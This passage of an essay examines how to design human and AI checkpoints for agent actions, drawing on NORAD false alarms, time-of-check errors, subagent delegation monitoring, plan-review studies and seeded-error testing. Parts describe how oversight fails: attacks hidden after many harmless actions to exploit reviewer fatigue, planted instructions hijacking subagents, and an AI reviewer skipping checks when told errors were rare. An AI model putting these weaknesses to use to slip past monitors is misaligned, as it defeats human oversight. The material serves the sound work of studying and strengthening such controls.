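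The threat assessment conference convened on 3 June prompted Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for launch as a precaution. Hart and Goldwater report that the plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. As at Kenwood, a correct verdict didn't stop an action that was already under way by another route.

The alarms ended safely for reasons besides the staging. The system used two kinds of evidence, the heat of a rocket motor and a radar track, and a fault in NORAD's computers couldn't produce false signs of both in the data that went directly to the command posts. The false data in June were also implausible because the numbers changed erratically and differed between command posts. According to the National Security Archive, Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously during a political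 crisis or a Soviet missile test.

Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding. They reasoned that both would be done under extreme pressure and involve different considerations. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they acknowledged "little or no formal study" of the question. Their recommendation is therefore expert opinion, and we can't tell from the alarms how the same officers with the same sensors would have done with a single combined decision.

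After the June alarms, the military also made its response depend more on the first verdict. A Defense Department fact sheet described by the National Security Archive lists a new rule that NORAD's commander must determine the country is under attack before anyone goes beyond basic precautions.

### When the facts change after the check

At 2:00 p.m. an engineer confirms that a job named "nightly-train" belongs to the user. The job finishes at 2:10, and a colleague starts another with the same name. At 2:20 a second engineer approves the command "cancel nightly-train", and the agent cancels the colleague's job. The first verdict was true when the engineer gave it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

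One protection is to bind the approval to the exact command, including arguments such as the job's number, as the consent ledger does. Approval to cancel abc123 then wouldn't cover another job with the same name. But binding doesn't help if the situation changes and the command stays the same. If a colleague starts waiting for abc123's output at 2:10, the approval still covers cancelling that job.

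Approvals can also expire. A fixed time limit is crude because some facts change faster than others. A job's owner seldom changes, but someone may start waiting for its output at any moment. Expiry is most useful for facts that software can't look up again, such as whether the user still wants the job cancelled.

For facts that software can look up, it is better to repeat the read-only probe just before the deletion. A single command that cancels abc123 only if the user still owns it is even better, provided the cluster can check and cancel in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between.

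In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this problem in 66 agent tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something the agent had read earlier that could have changed since. This count includes tasks where the problem was merely possible, so it doesn't measure how often the problem causes harm.

They also tested some defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that judged pairs of tools by their descriptions caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Combining pairs of tools into single operations cut the average delay between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks.

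There is little research so far on this problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one other paper on it. That paper found the problem common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

One drawback of separating the check from the action is that putting a person at the second checkpoint can stretch the gap between them from seconds to minutes or hours. Designers can reduce this problem by having people make their judgments early and software repeat the lookups when the action runs. Software can recheck who owns a job, but it can't as easily repeat a person's judgment about what "clean up the PR" allows.

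### Approval that stretches

The second engineer can easily read "ownership confirmed" as "safe to delete". Anthropic's classifier makes a similar mistake when it treats approval of an earlier action as consent to a new one that resembles it.

The risk grows when an agent delegates work to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the main agent requests looks authorized. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete job abc123 and its results folder. To a classifier that monitored only the subagent, the deletion would look like something the user had requested.

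Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user said. It can then refuse the delegation.

The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because planted instructions may have taken over the subagent during its work. It reviews everything the subagent did, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results. A veto at that point would be too late to prevent the subagent's actions, though the classifier could have blocked each one as it came up. Discarding the results would still protect the main agent from bad information, whereas a warning works only if the main agent heeds it.

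A veto also has to hold when the agent tries again. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

### Reviewing the plan and then the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it helps to involve people when an agent plans a task and again when it carries out the plan. The study randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, one could do both, and one could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model much weaker than those in current agents, and worked through six simulated errands. The table shows how often it got the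 right result.

| Errand | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people at either stage made no significant difference to the overall average, but it helped when the error arose at that stage. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out the second. This task never succeeded when people reviewed only the actions. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who reviewed the actions had a chance to correct it.

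The currency task shows why reviewers at the second checkpoint need a way to send work back to the first. A reviewer who can only respond to the steps listed can't easily add one the plan left out.

People also made some good plans worse. Editing slightly lowered the plans' average quality, and the alarm task went wrong more often when people could change a plan that was already correct. People were bad at recognizing bad plans, too. In the groups that couldn't edit, only 3% to 21% distrusted each of the three flawed plans. This is a reason not to assume that Claude Code's users, who reject plans far more often than prompts, are rejecting the flawed ones.

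He and colleagues assigned people at random, so the differences between groups are evidence of what involvement causes. But no group reviewed the plan and the actions together at one checkpoint, so the differences don't isolate the effect of separating the two reviews. Reviewing a plan is also not purely a perception check.

Software companies have long approved changes to their code in stages. A colleague reviews the code, and in some companies an outside board or senior manager must then approve its release. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, by Forsgren and colleagues, found that survey respondents with this kind of formal approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

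The first result partly follows from how performance was measured, because the measure included how quickly a team could release a change, and waiting for a board takes time. The result on failed changes is more relevant to whether a second approval catches errors, but it is a correlation. Companies that have suffered serious failures may be more likely to set up a board, so even a board that prevented some failures could appear to make no difference.

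## When a second checkpoint pays, and how to measure it

Adding a second checkpoint always takes time and doesn't always stop more errors. Two checkpoints stop the errors the first one catches, plus any it misses that the second one catches. If splitting the review makes people less careful at either checkpoint, the two can stop fewer errors than a single review would.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are sound, 30 are false-belief errors and 20 are wrong-action errors. A single combined review catches 20% of the false-belief errors and 60% of the wrong-action errors.

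In a split that works, the first checkpoint catches 60% of the false-belief errors, and the second catches 20% of those that remain and 50% of the wrong-action errors. In a split that fails, the first checkpoint is cursory and catches only 10% of the false-belief errors. The second reviewer trusts it and checks less carefully, catching 10% of the remaining false-belief errors and 40% of the wrong-action errors. Every checkpoint wrongly stops 5% of the sound actions that reach it.

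| Arrangement | False-belief errors stopped (of 30) | Wrong-action errors stopped (of 20) | All errors stopped (of 50) | Sound actions stopped (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined review | 6 | 12 | 18 | about 48 |
| Split that works | 18 + 2.4 | 10 | about 30 | about 93 |
| Split that fails | 3 + 2.7 | 8 | about 14 | about 93 |

A second checkpoint can nearly double false stops, because a sound action has to pass both. If the checkpoints wrongly stop shares *f₁* and *f₂* of sound actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop a share of 1 − (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*). At 5% each, that is 9.75%. If both checkpoints stop exactly the same sound actions, the total stays at 5%.

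### The break-even point

Call the number of false-belief errors *B* and the number of wrong-action errors *W*. A single review catches shares *b* and *w* of them. In the split, the first checkpoint catches a share *p* of the false-belief errors. The second catches *b₂* of the ones that remain and *w₂* of the wrong-action errors. The split stops more errors when

*B*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*b₂* − *b*] > *W*(*w* − *w₂*).

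In words, the extra false-belief errors it stops must outnumber the wrong-action errors it newly lets through.

For the split to outperform a single checkpoint, the first checkpoint needs to catch only 8% of the false-belief errors if the second reviewer stays as careful as in the split that works, but 26% if the second reviewer relaxes as in the split that fails.

Stopping more errors may still not be worth the time. Let *H* be the average cost of an error that gets through, *F* the cost of a false stop, and *T* the extra reviewing time. The split pays when

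(extra errors stopped) × *H* > (extra false stops) × *F* + *T*.

In the split that works, suppose a false stop wastes five minutes and the second checkpoint adds 20 seconds per action. The 45 extra false stops then waste about 226 minutes, and the extra reviewing takes about 333. That comes to 45 minutes for each of the 12.4 extra errors stopped, so the split is worthwhile if the average missed error wastes more time than that. If software does the perception check with a read-only probe and adds no reviewing time, the threshold falls to 18 minutes. An error that loses two days of a colleague's computing is well above both thresholds, while a bad edit that takes a minute to undo is below them.

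Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost and uses it to judge whether AI assistance saves time. With this threshold, people who disagree about how much an error costs can still use the same measurements.

### Why the second reviewer checks less

Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer responds to being told that errors are rare. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked 40 short briefs written by another model. Each brief contained nine figures that the reviewer could look up in company filings, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40.

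According to the prompt, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 600. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The reviewer's choice to skip it was therefore reasonable but based on a false belief, the same problem a perception check is supposed to catch in an agent. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

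A second checkpoint that receives only "facts confirmed" is in a similar position if the first one approves without checking. But Lijo tested one model with explicit costs in its prompt, so the result doesn't show how much people would relax their own checking.

Even accurate reassurance can cancel the benefit of a first checkpoint. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer searches until further searching would cost more than it saves. Let *q* be the share of work with an error, κ the average time needed to find one, *R* the cost of repairing it and *c* the cost of missing it. The best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*). After that much checking, a share *q*† of the work still has an error, and this share doesn't depend on *q*.

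If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, then *q*† is about 0.85%. Suppose a first checkpoint cuts the error rate reaching the second from 5% to 2.5%. The second reviewer should then check for 5.4 minutes instead of 8.9, which still leaves the final error rate at 0.85%. The first checkpoint saves the second reviewer time but doesn't make the results safer. Lijo derived this result for improvements in AI models, not for checkpoints, and hasn't tested it.

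The same reasoning favours using the two checkpoints to answer different questions. If both are used to catch ownership errors, a reviewer who knows the first one works has good reason to be less careful at the second. But knowing that the user owns job abc123 gives the reviewer no reason to spend less time judging whether deleting it is wise.

### Attention as a budget

People also become less careful as the number of reviews grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every request draws on. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

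*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches 20%.

Turan combined this formula with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them ambiguous, disguised or misleadingly alarming. Fixed rules or an AI model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action above a chosen score to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous actions through, while sending every action let 57% through. The safest share to send was also 64% with a capacity of 10, and was 72% with a capacity of 50.

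An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, such an attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions when the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the policy sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

These results follow from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and don't measure real people. The simulation also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the best percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

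The formula can still illustrate what a second checkpoint might do to one person's attention. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles 40 actions a day averages 94% reliability with one review per action. With two reviews per action, average reliability falls to about 65%, so an error that only one of the checkpoints looks for is much more likely to get through. If only 10 of the 40 actions get a second review, the average is 87%. The formula counts every review as equally tiring, but glancing at an owner's name probably takes less attention than judging whether a deletion is wise, and a software lookup takes none.

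### Which actions to split

The break-even condition favours two checkpoints when a missed error does a lot of harm and the first checkpoint is accurate and uses few resources. This suggests using two checkpoints for actions that are hard to undo, rest on a few facts, and leave evidence the overseer can get without relying on the agent.

The number of facts matters because each check can go wrong. If each check wrongly rejects a true belief 1% of the time, checking two facts stops about 2% of sound actions, and checking 20 stops about 18%. A long list also takes more time to check and is more likely to leave out the fact that matters. Without outside evidence, the overseer can only ask the agent again, which will catch few errors however long it takes.

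| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Facts it depends on | Outside evidence | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete job abc123 | No | Who owns it, whether it has saved results | The cluster's records | Two checkpoints, with software looking up the facts |
| Delete the originals after copying 110 files | Perhaps not | Whether the copies contain data | The copies themselves | Two checkpoints |
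| Edit one file in a project with version history | Yes | A few | The project's history | No checkpoint, with a review afterwards |
| Redesign a payment system | Partly | Hundreds | Tests, documents, colleagues | A review of the plan, then two checkpoints for its few permanent steps |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, similarly recommend concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects someone other than the user. Deleting a colleague's job would meet all three conditions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Only six clearly described where checkpoints go, and only four made clear whether the validator of the work is independent of the agent. Developers may have controls they don't describe, but outsiders can't learn much from current practice.

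An early check can save time even when the user can undo everything, because a false belief can spoil all the work that follows it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that compares the time users spend confirming an agent's steps with the time they would spend finding an error and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, intermediate confirmations cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The study compared several checks with one late check and didn't separate questions of fact from questions of action. A model based on time also leaves out harm that redoing the work can't repair.

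### Telling a working checkpoint from a rubber stamp

In the invented example, the two splits have similar approval rates. The split that works approves 87.7% of actions and the one that fails approves 89.4%, although the first stops more than twice as many errors. To tell them apart, an organization needs to seed known errors and count how many each split stops.

Airports already use seeded errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Airports use it to measure screeners' performance and give them feedback, because real threats are too rare for either purpose.

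A seeded error should match the kind of error the checkpoint is meant to catch. To seed a false-belief error, a tester could replace the user's job number in a delete request with a colleague's, leaving the cluster's record correct. To seed a wrong-action error, the tester could add the user's results folder to a delete request that identifies the job correctly. The system must cancel the seeded action even if the reviewer approves it.

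Reviewers can catch some kinds of error far more often than others. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions about an agent's commands. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project gives that name, and the log above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server. The players volunteered, worked against a clock, and saw threats in about a third of the prompts, so the rates wouldn't carry over to real work. Still, a test that used only destructive commands would give little information about how often reviewers catch threats in commands that look routine.

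*EverydayBench* (2026), which evaluates agents on everyday digital tasks, planted 472 errors to test its AI judges. A judge using a single prompt caught 97.4% of citations swapped for ones from an unrelated site, but only 73.9% of cases where the wrong person or thing had replaced the right one. The second kind of error is closer to picking the wrong job, and an average over both kinds would hide how much more often the judge misses it.

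Seeds can also be too easy. The first 100 errors written for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, were so basic that the models caught them all. Making harder ones required deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. A comparable seed for an agent would be a request that doesn't say who owns the job, so the right answer is "unknown".

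### Sound cases alongside the errors

A reviewer who blocks everything catches every seeded error. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case among AI overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of these errors, however much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checking. But as that account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one overseer wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the problem without eliminating it. The two Claude models in the study barely changed.

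A standard measure called *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the catch rate with the false-stop rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the formula as

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-stop rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A score of zero means the reviewer stops sound and unsound actions equally often.

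| Reviewer (invented) | Catch rate | False-stop rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Rubber stamp | 10% | 5% | 0.36 |
| Suspicious of everything | 99% | 96% | 0.58 |

The suspicious reviewer has the highest catch rate but is little better than the rubber stamp at telling good actions from bad. *d*′ doesn't account for which mistakes do more harm, so an organization still needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate the break-even point.

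Measuring false stops requires sound cases, and the same paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For an agent, one such case is a job that belongs to the user but runs under a team account. The tester also has to verify that the sound cases contain no errors. *EverydayBench*'s full judging system flagged 14 of 120 unmodified cases (11.7%), but some of those may have contained real errors that nobody had planted.

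### How often to plant errors, and what to record

Frequent seeds make reviewers look better than they are. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory setting may account for some of the difference, but laboratory experiments that varied only how often targets appeared have found the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten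 did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Planting errors is better justified as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to keep them alert. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two reviewers per image with one reviewer who also saw many extra images containing targets. In their more realistic experiment, the extra targets raised both catches and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve reviewers' ability to tell images with targets from those without. The study started with only 14 observers, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

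Results accumulate slowly when seeds are rare. If a reviewer catches six of 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 26% and 88%. If a team catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. Measuring a checkpoint across many reviewers will therefore usually be more practical than grading each person.

Each reviewer should get seeds both early and late in a session, so that the organization can measure any decline by comparing each person's late results with their own early ones.

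Review times can reveal people who approve too quickly to have read anything, but a fast answer may be right when the owner's name is plainly visible. Recording whether the reviewer opened the evidence is more informative. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where it hadn't. If people show the same pattern, they need to be prompted to open the record. If they open it and still approve the error, the record may be confusing.

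Some seeded errors should enter after the first checkpoint, with a false note that someone has confirmed the facts. Comparing how often the second reviewer catches the same errors with and without that note would measure how much less carefully the reviewer checks when told the facts are confirmed.

### The missing experiment

In existing comparisons of one check with two, the two checks usually get more total time. In Cymek's first experiment with simulated mammograms, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%. But the pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 for people working alone, so a single inspector with 15 seconds might have done as well.

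A decisive experiment would give the same reviewers the same facts and the same total time under each arrangement, in random order and with different but equally difficult cases. It would need three arrangements:

- **One verdict.** The reviewer sees the command, the job's owner and the user's words together, then approves or refuses.
- **Two questions, one verdict.** The screen shows the same information, but the reviewer has to name the job's owner before giving the verdict.
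- **Two checkpoints.** The reviewer names the owner from the same record before seeing the command, and a wrong match stops the action there. Otherwise the command appears and the reviewer gives a second verdict.

Without the second arrangement, a good result for two checkpoints might come entirely from asking about ownership. Reviewers should be able to divide a fixed session between cases as they choose, because a strict limit for each checkpoint could cut off a difficult question and leave time unused on an easy one.

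The researchers would test each arrangement on cases with seeded errors of both kinds at the same low rate, along with sound cases that look odd. They would compare catch rates for each kind of error and the rate of false stops. They should decide in advance how much weight to give a missed error and a false stop, so that they can't later choose weights that favour one arrangement.

Researchers need more seeded errors to detect a smaller improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 36% to 61%, as in the invented example, they would need about 60 per arrangement. For an improvement from 50% to 60%, they would need about 390, or 39,000 actions per arrangement if one action in 100 is seeded. They would need even more because one person's verdicts tend to be similar. Most laboratories couldn't run a study that large, but a company with thousands of users could plant an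 error or two in each person's work, with their consent.

A version with AI reviewers would be much easier to run and would use a fixed amount of computing in place of time. Lijo's 540 sessions cost $9.27 at list prices. The result would apply directly to products that use a classifier instead of a person, but it couldn't show how a second checkpoint affects people who get tired of answering.
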